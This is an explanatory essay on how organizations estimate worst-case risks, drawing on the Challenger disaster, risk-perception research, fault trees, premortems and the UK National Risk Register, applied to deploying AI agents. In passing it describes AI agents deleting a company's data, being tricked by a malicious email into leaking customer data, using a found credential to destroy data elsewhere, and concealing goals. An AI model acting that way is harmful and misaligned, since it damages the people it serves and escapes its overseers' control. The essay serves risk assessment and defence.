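Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

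The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one every 68 flights. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been 39 percent. With the managers' figure, it would have been less than one in a million.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin and colleagues at NASA applied the agency's final risk model to earlier flights. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, after many repairs and redesigns. They knew how both shuttles had been lost, which makes the early dangers easier to see. If their estimates are right, however, even the engineers in 1986 were too optimistic by a factor of about ten.

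The managers could point to 24 flights without a loss before the Challenger accident. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of such a run is 0.9^24, or 8 percent, and at 1 in 100 it is 79 percent. The run was some evidence against the highest estimates, but it gave almost no reason to prefer 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was a better guide. Feynman cites a range safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 of their flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The officer allowed for early mistakes and for the special care taken with crewed flights, and still thought a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

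Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have deliberately understated the risk to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which could be wishful thinking. The record doesn't establish which it was, though the shuttle is often used as an example of wishful thinking. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), a review of experiments on wishful thinking, Krizan and Windschitl found that wanting an outcome reliably raised people's expectation of it in card-guessing games, but found little good evidence of this effect elsewhere. Whatever the motive, the people responsible for the program gave odds about a thousand times better than those given by the people who worked on the hardware. An outsider who wants a credible figure should ask both groups separately.

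### When people overestimate rare harms

People overestimate some dangers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people judged accidents to kill about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from botulism and tornadoes. Dramatic deaths get more news coverage and come to mind more easily, and the same could be true of a story about an agent that deletes a company's data in nine seconds.

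Whether people give a rare event too much or too little weight also depends on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had some people read the odds of a gamble and others learn them by sampling outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was. Those who sampled chose as if it were less likely, partly because many of them had never seen it happen. A team that has worked beside an agent for six months without trouble is like the people who sampled, while a director who has just read about PocketOS is more like those who read the odds.

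These findings are consistent with the evidence that people's ranges are too narrow, because they concern a different judgment. Someone can overestimate how often a named event happens and still underestimate how bad it could be. A company could easily put the chance of a deleted database at 20 percent a year, when the true figure is closer to 3 percent, and also underestimate the loss as one day's work. Multiplying both estimates by a safety factor would make the first error worse while correcting the second. An assessor should ask about frequency and size separately.

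### Whether the question creates the error

Some psychologists argue that this kind of overconfidence is partly an artefact of the experiments. Lichtenstein and colleagues note, for example, that a researcher who uses only a few questions may happen to pick misleading ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. That cannot explain the finance officers' results, because the researchers did not choose the S&P 500 to mislead them.

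People can be far too confident when they estimate an extreme value themselves, but slightly too cautious when they judge one that someone else supplied. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people for the 10th or 90th percentile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. The truth lay beyond those values 24 percent of the time, rather than the 10 percent expected from accurate estimates. They then gave the median answers to another group and asked how likely the truth was to lie beyond each. This group put the chance at 34 percent on average, and the actual rate was 26 percent.

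An experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, which Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe, found an even larger difference. When participants gave percentiles, 34 percent of true values fell outside their 98 percent ranges. When others gave the probability that a quantity exceeded a stated value, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people, 5 percent fell outside.

Juslin, Winman and Hansson propose an explanation in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (2007). People recall a few similar cases and assume all cases vary only as much as these do, but a small sample usually leaves out the extremes. If so, people's memories have the same weakness as the company's record of 20 incidents. Judging whether a given value is too high depends much less on the sample's most extreme values.

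Changing the format does not remove the error entirely. Soll and Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), found that random variation in how wide people make their ranges explains part of the apparent overconfidence. Most of the overconfidence remained after they allowed for this variation, and some ranges were only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be.

As critics note, no single miss rate, such as 46 percent, applies to every way of asking. Boards and insurers who ask "What is the worst loss you can expect?" are using the form that produces the largest errors. They would probably do better to name several amounts, such as $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and ask for the chance that the loss exceeds each. The amounts should span a wide range, because any one of them could act as an anchor. The evidence for this format is promising but limited, since Seaver and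 colleagues tested only seven to nine students per group and asked them about almanac facts.

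## Harms that never make it onto the list

A manager who estimates the chance of losing more than $10 million can only count the kinds of loss that come to mind. At PocketOS, nobody would have counted the deletion, because nobody there knew what the token could do. Wider ranges and better questions do little to correct this error, since a harm that nobody has listed in effect gets a probability of zero. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on finding risks in technology projects, describes such risks as "implicitly assumed and unmanaged", meaning that the organization accepts them without deciding to.

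An obvious remedy is to end the list with a line for "anything else." Psychologists have tested how well people fill in that line.

### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. Fault trees break a failure down into its possible causes, and engineers use them to analyze systems such as nuclear reactors. The one in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems".

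Slovic and colleagues report that some students saw the full tree, while others saw one of two shorter versions with three branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures had each cause. The researchers warned in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, so anyone who saw a shorter tree should have moved the missing branches' share into "other". They also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

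| Who answered | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the people who saw the full tree. For example, the students among them gave 19.5 percent to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "other", for a total of 46.8.

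Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still visible. In the first shortened tree, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent. Those students' answers were almost the same as if they had believed the missing causes did not exist and had scaled up everything else in proportion. That would have given the battery 43.2 percent and "other" 12.8 percent.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but the mechanics did slightly better than that suggests. They moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same tree, though with so few mechanics the difference may be partly chance. Still, although they must have seen plenty of faulty starters at work, the mechanics failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

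A second study repeated the result. People who saw a shortened tree also judged failures to start, from all causes together, to be less likely. This matters more for a worst case than the first result, because a board that reads a short list of an agent's risks may conclude that the agent is fairly safe overall, as well as misjudge which risks are most important.

The experiment is limited as evidence about disasters because it concerned an everyday nuisance. The "correct" shares were also other people's estimates, not repair records, so the experiment shows that people's answers depend heavily on the diagram, but not which answers were closest to the truth.

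Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate what a diagram leaves out: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each would call for a different remedy. If the missing causes don't come to mind, people need prompts. If people are unsure where a cause belongs, and so might file an ignition fault under "battery" when there is no ignition branch, clearer categories would help. If they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, having outsiders challenge the list would help, as red teams do in the UK's national risk assessment.

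### Links between familiar parts

Some of the worst omissions involve parts of a system that everyone knows about. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which specialists had overlooked or misjudged a route to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical control cables ran too close together. The DC-10 airliner failed in several early flights because its designers did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

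An inventory of components would have listed the cooling systems, the cables and the cargo compartment but still missed both failures. To find them, someone had to ask what else would fail at the same time. The equivalent question for an agent is which safeguards the same credential could disable.

A safeguard can also make the worst case worse. Slovic and colleagues note that dams and levees give people a false sense of security and encourage building on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. Similarly, a company might give its agent wider access because a human approves every large payment. The approval step makes a loss less likely, but the wider access means a larger loss if that step fails.

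Past experience limits which harms people list, as well as the numbers they give. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers on flood plains thought they should worry about. He attributed this to an inability to imagine floods that had never happened.

### How detail changes a probability

If people forget what they aren't shown, the natural remedy is to show them more. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a general description, such as "a data breach", with a list of the particular events it covers. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains the effects of unpacking. It proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

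The theory assigns each description A a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person sees. The judged probability that A is true rather than an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

When a general description A is split into separate parts A₁ and A₂, the parts together have at least as much support as A, so s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Listing the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid.

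Suppose a director sees 1 unit of support for "the agent causes a serious loss this year" and 9 for "it does not". The director's judged probability of a serious loss is 1/10, or 10 percent. A colleague then replaces the first description with "it leaks customer data, pays out false refunds or locks customers out", and the director's support for it rises to 2. The agent is the same, but the judged probability is now 2/11, or about 18 percent.

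Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a supplier describes each way its filters, approval steps and monitoring would prevent a loss, the support for "it does not" might rise from 9 to 14, and the estimated probability of a loss would fall to 1/15, or about 7 percent. A risk assessment with one line on what could fail and three pages on the safeguards will probably produce a low estimate, even if all of it is true.

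Unpacking a broad category into specific harms helps to recover neglected ones, but it can also make them seem more important than they are. Fischhoff and colleagues found that presenting one branch of their fault tree as two separate branches made it seem more important. An assessor who divides data leaks into five lines and leaves payments as one may give data leaks too much weight in the overall estimate. Discussing a remote danger can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues report that when leading researchers publicly raised hypothetical risks from recombinant DNA in the 1970s, speculation spread and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

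Support theory does not establish whether 10 or 18 percent is closer to the truth. The higher figure is probably better if the director had forgotten about refunds, and the lower one if the list consists of vivid but unlikely possibilities. Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people give to separate parts tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole. An assessor should therefore ask for the total as well, check it against the sum of the parts, and have the estimators reconcile any difference. It also helps to ask "in how many companies out of 100?" instead of "how probable is it?", because the discrepancy was smaller when people judged frequencies.

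### The premortem

Unpacking works only if someone can supply the parts. A popular way to generate them is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite or cautious to mention. The team members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

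A premortem makes it acceptable to mention problems. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had definitely occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the extra reasons could be new dangers or restatements of the same one. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, points out that this finding is weaker than the claim advocates often base on it, that a premortem makes people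 30 percent better at foreseeing problems. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the study gives no basis for the word "correctly".

Later experiments tested the premortem itself, though most measured confidence in a plan. In a 2010 study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, summarized in *The premortem*, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott got a similar result in *Premortem* (2020), with 53 students and a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Their second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the exercise alone and those who did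 it in groups, but it was too small to rule one out.

Lower confidence is welcome in people who are usually overconfident, but it does not mean they have found the right dangers, and it may not last. In the 2010 study, confidence rose again once the students had thought of solutions, and it rose most among those who had done the premortem. An organization that wants a worst-case estimate should probably collect it before the team starts fixing the plan.

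The best evidence that premortems find missing harms comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a 2016 paper by Gallop and his colleagues. Gallop randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project in which something unforeseen had gone wrong. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and were more likely to identify what had gone wrong in the real project.

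This is the right kind of test, because it compares people's lists with a danger that occurred. But the 101 people made up only about 20 teams, all working on the same scenario. Brainstorming is also easy to beat. For an organization with an AI agent, a comparison with a systematic search through everything the agent can reach would be more useful.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem generally reduced participants' confidence, particularly compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more than on their own skill or effort, and it made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants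 were individuals thinking about their own performance, so teams may behave differently. If they don't, a team that deploys an agent could fill its list with hackers and faulty models and leave out the permissions it gave the agent.

A premortem takes little effort and seems worth doing, mainly because it brings out what people know but have not said. It cannot reveal anything that nobody in the room knows, so a team should find out what the agent can access before imagining the failure.

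### The same question, system by system

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, and managers ask the support team, "What could go wrong with our support agent?" The team mentions wrong answers, rude replies and an outage. It estimates a 4 percent chance that the agent will cause more than $1 million of harm in the next year.

The managers then list every system the agent can reach and ask the same question about each.

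| System | What the agent can do there | Harm pathway | Chance of more than $1 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | Edit articles | It publishes a false refund policy, which the retailer has to honor | 2% |
| Customer records | Search and send | A malicious email tricks it into sending out other customers' data | 5% |
| Refunds | Pay up to $500 without approval | It pays 2,000 or more false claims over a weekend | 3% |
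| Accounts | Reset passwords | Thieves take over customers' accounts | 3% |
| Shared files | Read everything | It finds a credential for another system and deletes data there | 2% |
| Anything else | Unknown | Unknown | 3% |

The answers are inconsistent. The team gave 5 percent to the customer records alone, more than the 4 percent it gave to everything together. The rows add up to 18 percent, and if the pathways are independent, the chance of at least one is still nearly 17 percent.

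To check the total, the managers ask how many of 100 similar retailers would suffer this much harm from such an agent in a year, and the team says eight. The team then reviews the rows and notices that one malicious email could cause both the data leak and the stolen accounts, so it has partly counted the same attack twice. It also decides that 2,000 false refunds in a weekend would probably set off a fraud alert. It lowers those rows but not "anything else", which people tend to underestimate. If the rows still add up to 12 percent, the team should report a range of 8 to 12 percent and explain the difference.

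The team should keep even the rows it now considers unlikely, because it has not yet estimated how far above $1 million each loss could go. The exposure of the credential in the shared files is among the least likely harms in the table, but it could easily cause the largest loss, depending on which system the credential opens.

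## The UK National Risk Register

The UK government lists the emergencies that could seriously damage the country and estimates how bad each could be. The full National Security Risk Assessment is secret, but since 2008 the government has published a version called the National Risk Register. The procedure is a useful model for anyone who must ask an organization for a worst case, but it failed badly on pandemics, which officials had ranked as the country's most serious kind of emergency.

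### How a department writes a worst case

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject day to day. The health department owns pandemics, for example, and the energy department owns national power cuts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, take over from these departments for the largest emergencies. The government gave the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept the departments as owners, arguing that they understand their risks best (UK Government, 2025). The departments may also want their own plans to look adequate, so the procedure depends on outsiders challenging what they write.

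A risk's owner describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which must be "challenging yet plausible", and supports it with evidence such as intelligence reports, data and past events. Officials used 25,000 pieces of data for the assessment they finished in autumn 2022, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023).

In 2014 and 2016, officials left out of the register any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, which is about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 the limit was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year is 500 times smaller than the once-in-200-years cutoff in the payroll example. Officials also left out a risk if its consequences resembled those of a more likely one, which kept the list short.

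The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period and converts it to a score from 1 to 5. Impact has a separate score. The table gives the 2023 scales, with deaths and economic cost as examples of impact.

| Score | Likelihood: chance in the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
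| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts. A 25 percent chance over five years is 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or 5.6 percent a year, while the same chance over two years is 13.4 percent a year. A cyber attack can therefore be about 2.4 times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same score. For attacks, officials estimate likelihood by judging whether anyone intends the attack, whether they have the capability and how vulnerable the target is.

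Owners assess a risk's impact on human welfare, behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The behavior category includes public outrage, which an organization estimating its own losses could easily overlook. OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal did little direct damage, but the outrage helped bring about new regulation.

Each step up the impact scale means about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost. The top step has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and 820,000 deaths get the same score. If the scale continued at the same rate, 820,000 deaths would score 9.

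Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then review the owner's work. They add information, point out uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent scores. The Cabinet Office reports in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that each panel now has an independent chair. Finally, officials plot each risk as a point on a chart of likelihood against impact. In the individual risk summaries, they add lines to the point to show how uncertain the estimate is.

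### Why every risk needs the same standard

Suppose one department describes a typical bad storm and another describes the worst plausible cyber attack. Ministers who compared the two would probably spend too much on computer security and too little on flood defenses, even if both descriptions were accurate. Asking every department for the worst plausible version of its risk removes this source of error. It also gives departments less freedom to choose a mild version when they want to look well prepared, or an alarming one when they want money.

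The standard is loose because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. The payroll company, for example, could defend either $4 million or $40 million as its worst-case loss. The likelihood score shows that the larger loss is rarer, but a reader who sees only "3 percent, $4 million" can't tell how much worse the loss could get.

A briefing can also pair a likelihood with the wrong impact. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3 percent a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and gave the reasonable worst case as 750,000 deaths. The 3 percent was the chance of a pandemic of any size, but a new minister could easily have taken it for the chance of 750,000 deaths, which must be lower.

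### Two diseases and nothing between them

From 2014 to 2019, the national assessments contained one scenario for pandemic influenza and one for any other emerging infectious disease. Hallett reports the number of deaths officials assumed in each.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

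Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, even with lockdowns and vaccines. Officials had assumed that any new disease other than influenza would kill about a thousandth as many.

The health department based the smaller scenario solely on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003. It did so even though its expert committee had warned in 2013 that, beyond calling an event of this kind likely, it could not estimate the likelihood or impact. The department let one past event set the upper limit, much as flood-plain managers seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods.

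The gap arose because officials assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. The inclusion threshold did not exclude a pandemic from a new coronavirus, which was far more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule against scenarios with similar consequences probably made it more attractive to let influenza stand for the rest, because any pandemic would fill hospitals and keep people off work. The government still argued in 2023 that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other airborne diseases. But officials had given little thought to the large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation that a different disease might require.

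The two death tolls also relied on opposite assumptions about safeguards, although both were supposed to be reasonable worst cases. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza estimate of 820,000 deaths because their effect would depend on the virus. For the SARS estimate of 200 deaths, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. They did not consider what would happen if a disease like SARS escaped contact tracing and spread as widely as influenza.

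A simple calculation shows how much this left out. The number of deaths depends on how many people fall ill and what share of them die. In the 2019 influenza scenario, 32.8 million people, half the population, fell ill and 2.5 percent of them died. In the SARS scenario, only 2,000 people fell ill, but about 10 percent of them died. The table adds three invented combinations of these two numbers.

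| People who fall ill | Share who die | Deaths | In the 2019 assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | Yes, as SARS |
| 656,000 (1% of the population) | 10% | 65,600 | No |
| 32.8 million | 1% | 328,000 | No |
| 32.8 million | 2.5% | 820,000 | Yes, as influenza |
| 32.8 million | 10% | 3.28 million | No |

The invented rows are not forecasts, and experts might have had good reasons to exclude some of them, especially the last. But if the review panels had seen all five rows, someone would have had to give those reasons.

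### What the Covid-19 Inquiry criticized

Hallett called the missing scenario a fundamental error. She rejected several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared in recent years.

The omission looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Experts across the Western world had also ranked influenza first, and Hallett agrees that it is still the greatest pandemic risk. But the 2013 committee gave its warning without hindsight. So did Deirdre Hine, who expressed unease in her 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

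A worst case can also distract people from the likely case. Mark Sedwill, the UK's most senior civil servant when Covid-19 arrived, told the Covid Inquiry that the government acted slowly at first because it focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was, and not enough on what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). A board that asks for a worst case should therefore also ask for the most likely outcome.

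Hallett also found that officials did not always explain which safeguards a scenario assumed. For the influenza scenario, they stated that it ignored countermeasures but did not then work out which countermeasures could reduce the death toll. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

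Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The government did not produce the plan when the Inquiry asked for it, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Anyone who relies on a worst case that assumes a backup or an approval step should ask to see that safeguard working.

Officials assessed each emergency largely on its own. In July 2019, Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Katharine Hammond to warn that one risk can amplify others and that the method did not capture this well enough. Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the assessment. She agreed to explore the problem, but the pandemic began within months.

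Much of the economic damage came from the response to the pandemic. In 2022 a government board noted that lockdown was part of the reason GDP fell 25 percent between February and April 2020, and that officials still had no full risk assessment for such measures. An organization that uses an AI agent has a similar gap if it ignores the harm that switching the agent off could cause. If the payroll company no longer has staff who can prepare payments, stopping the agent to prevent further errors could delay everyone's pay.

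Hallett also criticised officials for paying too little attention to sources of vulnerability other than age and illness, such as poverty, and for not connecting the estimated harm to what the country could do about it. She proposed using the risk to decide which capabilities to build, then recalculating the risk to account for existing capabilities. At PocketOS, for instance, a recent backup stored elsewhere would have made the worst case much milder.

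The errors spread because other governments copied the assessment. Scottish officials replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones but did not adequately analyze what might make Scotland different. A company that fills in its supplier's risk template could inherit the supplier's omissions in the same way.

### The engineers' advice and what it would cost

In January 2021 the Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for the first external review of its method. The academy submitted its advice that September and later published the lessons for a wider audience in *Building resilience*. The academy recommended that officials write several scenarios for each risk, study how risks depend on one another, and set priorities more by impact and preparedness than by likelihood.

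The advice on likelihood is reasonable because the chance of a rare event is hard to estimate, and an unlikely disaster does just as much damage if it happens. But an insurer can't set a premium without a probability, and a team that ignores likelihood has no obvious point to stop adding scenarios. The academy also notes that a detailed scenario may be almost certain not to happen in that exact form. A practical compromise is to write the scenarios first, then estimate the chance of a loss at least as large as the one in each scenario, whatever the cause.

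The academy describes several ways to generate and test scenarios. In red teaming, an independent group challenges an organization's plans and assumptions, looks for flaws in the logic and proposes alternatives. One form, "what if" analysis, is well established in the chemical industry. People from different disciplines state the problem, brainstorm what could go wrong and what would follow, and then evaluate the risks. In "grim storytelling", decision-makers work through a situation in which every option has a bad result and discuss what they could have done differently. Grim storytelling seems more useful for practicing decisions than for estimating losses.

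Two of the academy's case studies are especially relevant to AI agents. In one, the consulting firm KPMG helped an insurer check whether a major cyber attack could cost more than its reserves. KPMG started from seven general routes of attack and used a different method for each level of uncertainty. It modelled predictable threats mathematically from past events and brainstormed about logical threats that had never occurred. For severe, unpredictable threats, it considered the impact and the possible response. It also looked for points where losses could accumulate. An insurer that covers many companies using the same AI agent faces this risk, because one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

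In the other study, for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, researchers assumed that one part of the electricity or communications network had failed, whatever the reason, and traced the effects into water, rail and road networks. They lacked data on many connections, so in most cases they assumed that assets near each other were linked. An organization can likewise ask what else would stop if a given system failed, before discussing how an agent might cause the failure.

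The academy collected 17 case studies, which mostly describe how organizations use these techniques. The studies are weak evidence that the techniques make worst-case estimates more accurate.

Hammond responded to the criticism mainly by telling the Inquiry that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. She also argued that no government can plan for everything, and that officials should use risk assessment to identify capabilities they can adapt quickly.

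Hammond's concern about workload is a persuasive argument against writing hundreds of scenarios, but much less so against writing a third one for the risk at the top of the list. The 89 risks required 25,000 pieces of data, or about 280 each. Three scenarios for every risk would require about 75,000 if each scenario needed as much evidence. But officials could add scenarios for only the most serious risks. Five entries on the public 2023 chart had the top impact score, so two more scenarios for each would add only ten.

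### The 2023 and 2026 editions

After Covid-19, officials replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, welcomed the change but complained that the numbers still seemed to be based on influenza. Its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* pointed out that the scenario's figures, 4 percent of people who fall ill needing hospital treatment and 2.5 percent dying, came from the government's 2011 influenza strategy. The government's pandemic modelling group had advised in 2018 that it could not rule out a death rate above 2.5 percent.

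The earlier death tolls fit this complaint. In 2016 officials assumed that 30 million people would fall ill and 2.5 percent of them would die, which gives 750,000 deaths. In 2019 they used the same 2.5 percent but assumed 32.8 million people would fall ill, which gives 820,000. The worst case rose by 70,000 deaths, apparently because officials had updated the number of people and not because they had learned anything new about disease. A worst case can therefore look updated when its most important assumption has not changed. These figures do not prove that anchoring was the cause, since officials may have reconsidered the 2.5 percent each time and decided to keep it.

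The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on July 14. It covers 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and 8 are linked scenarios. The government's guide to the register puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in the next five years at 5 to 25 percent. The pandemic scenario now covers an unknown disease but still assumes that half the population falls ill, though the guide says the true share could be higher or lower.

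One of the new risks is a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists possible effects including the shutdown of communications, transport, border control and financial systems. The government estimates the likelihood at between 1 percent and more than 25 percent, and the impact at between moderate and catastrophic. On the 2023 cost scale, that impact would be anything from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of pounds. Such a wide range is more informative than a single figure because it shows how little is known about this risk.

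Officials also raised the impact score for a water supply failure to the highest level after further analysis indicated much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. This is an encouraging sign that closer study of the consequences can lead officials to raise a worst case.

The Cabinet Office is taking longer to adopt multiple scenarios. In its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it announced a review of the method and a pilot with the academy that would consider a broader range of scenarios. The review was still under way in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office planned to apply the lessons from 2027, more than five years after the academy gave its advice.

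In 2026 the government also set up a red team to challenge its assessment of 23 emergency response capabilities, with support from the Government Office for Science. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* records that Hallett had asked for red teams from outside government and the civil service. The government's description does not make clear whether this team meets that condition.

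### Where the government puts AI

The Register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, which does damage gradually over years. It assesses the 26 chronic risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*. The Register therefore has no reasonable worst case for AI itself that a company or insurer could compare with its own.

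CLTR objected to this in 2023, arguing that AI could also cause acute harm by making accidents and cyber attacks worse. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. He replied that the government kept all risks under review, that the existing Register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Five months later, the guide to the new edition still listed AI as an example of a chronic risk.

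One argument for the government's approach is that it plans for the consequences that many emergencies share. A failed payment system needs much the same response whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update caused it. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they are responsible for. The guide notes, for example, that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

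But the cause matters when officials estimate how likely an emergency is and how many systems could fail together. If thousands of organizations use agents built on the same model, one fault could affect many of them on the same day. An agent that disabled a payment network in an afternoon would fit the government's definition of an acute risk. The PocketOS deletion was also acute, though it affected only one company and its customers.

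The government has used multiple scenarios for AI elsewhere. Shortly before the new Register came out, the Government Office for Science published five possible futures for 2030. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarizes them. They range from slow progress to AI that outperforms experts, conceals its goals and has significant control over critical systems. The office chose factors that were important and uncertain, including AI's capability, safety and adoption, and defined two extremes for each. This method is close to the academy's advice, but the scenarios are meant for testing policies, so an organization could not use them directly to estimate a loss.

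### What a single organization can use

Most of the Register's structure would work in a company. Each agent can have an owner who knows its work and writes the scenario, and someone with no stake in the agent can challenge that scenario. A company with several agents should ask every owner the same question, because otherwise the agent with the most candid owner will look the most dangerous.

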